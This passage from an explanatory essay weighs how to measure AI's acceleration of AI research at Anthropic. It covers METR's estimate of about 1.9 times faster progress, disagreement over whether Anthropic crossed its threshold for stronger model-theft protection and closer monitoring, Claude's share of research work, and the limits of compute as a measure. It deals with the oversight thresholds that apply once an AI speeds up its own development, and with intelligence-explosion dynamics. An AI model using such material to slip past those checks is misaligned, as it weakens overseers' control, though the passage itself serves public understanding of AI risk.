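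Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it is hard to know exactly how much AI is speeding up the research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

These data don't establish that general intelligence is growing twice as fast. For that to follow, equal numbers of index points would have to represent equal amounts of intelligence, and easily checked tasks would have to be typical of thinking in general. METR warns that its index may overstate real progress because easily checked tasks may not be typical, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It also says the estimate could be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

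Even a true doubling wouldn't be an intelligence explosion unless the gains fed back strongly enough to keep raising the pace. METR found that AI's contribution was growing. It also saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding. Staff said that research still advances mainly through people working with AI rather than AI working alone.

The choice of measure already has practical consequences. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has a safety threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Once AI reaches that point, the company plans to have stronger protection against theft of its models and closer monitoring of its AI development. Whether AI has reached it depends on what counts as a year of progress, and an estimate of 1.9 with a margin from 1.5 to 2.8 includes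 values below and above the threshold of two. Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold by July. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote after reading the assessment that Anthropic seems to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

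### Share of the work and computing power

Anthropic also tracks how much of its research AI does. Since August 2026, Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development and taken some part in more than 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). This measure is more useful for the growth models than a test score because it concerns research labour directly. But the share can rise without AI improving if staff hand over more work that AI could already do. It can also stay the same while AI gets much better at the work it already leads.

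Computing power is easier to count than any of these, and laws and company policies often use it to decide which models need extra scrutiny. But it can miss an acceleration in capability, as it would have at Anthropic, where METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. According to thezvi, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently. Training compute would track intelligence only if algorithms did not improve, and they would improve in an intelligence explosion driven by software.
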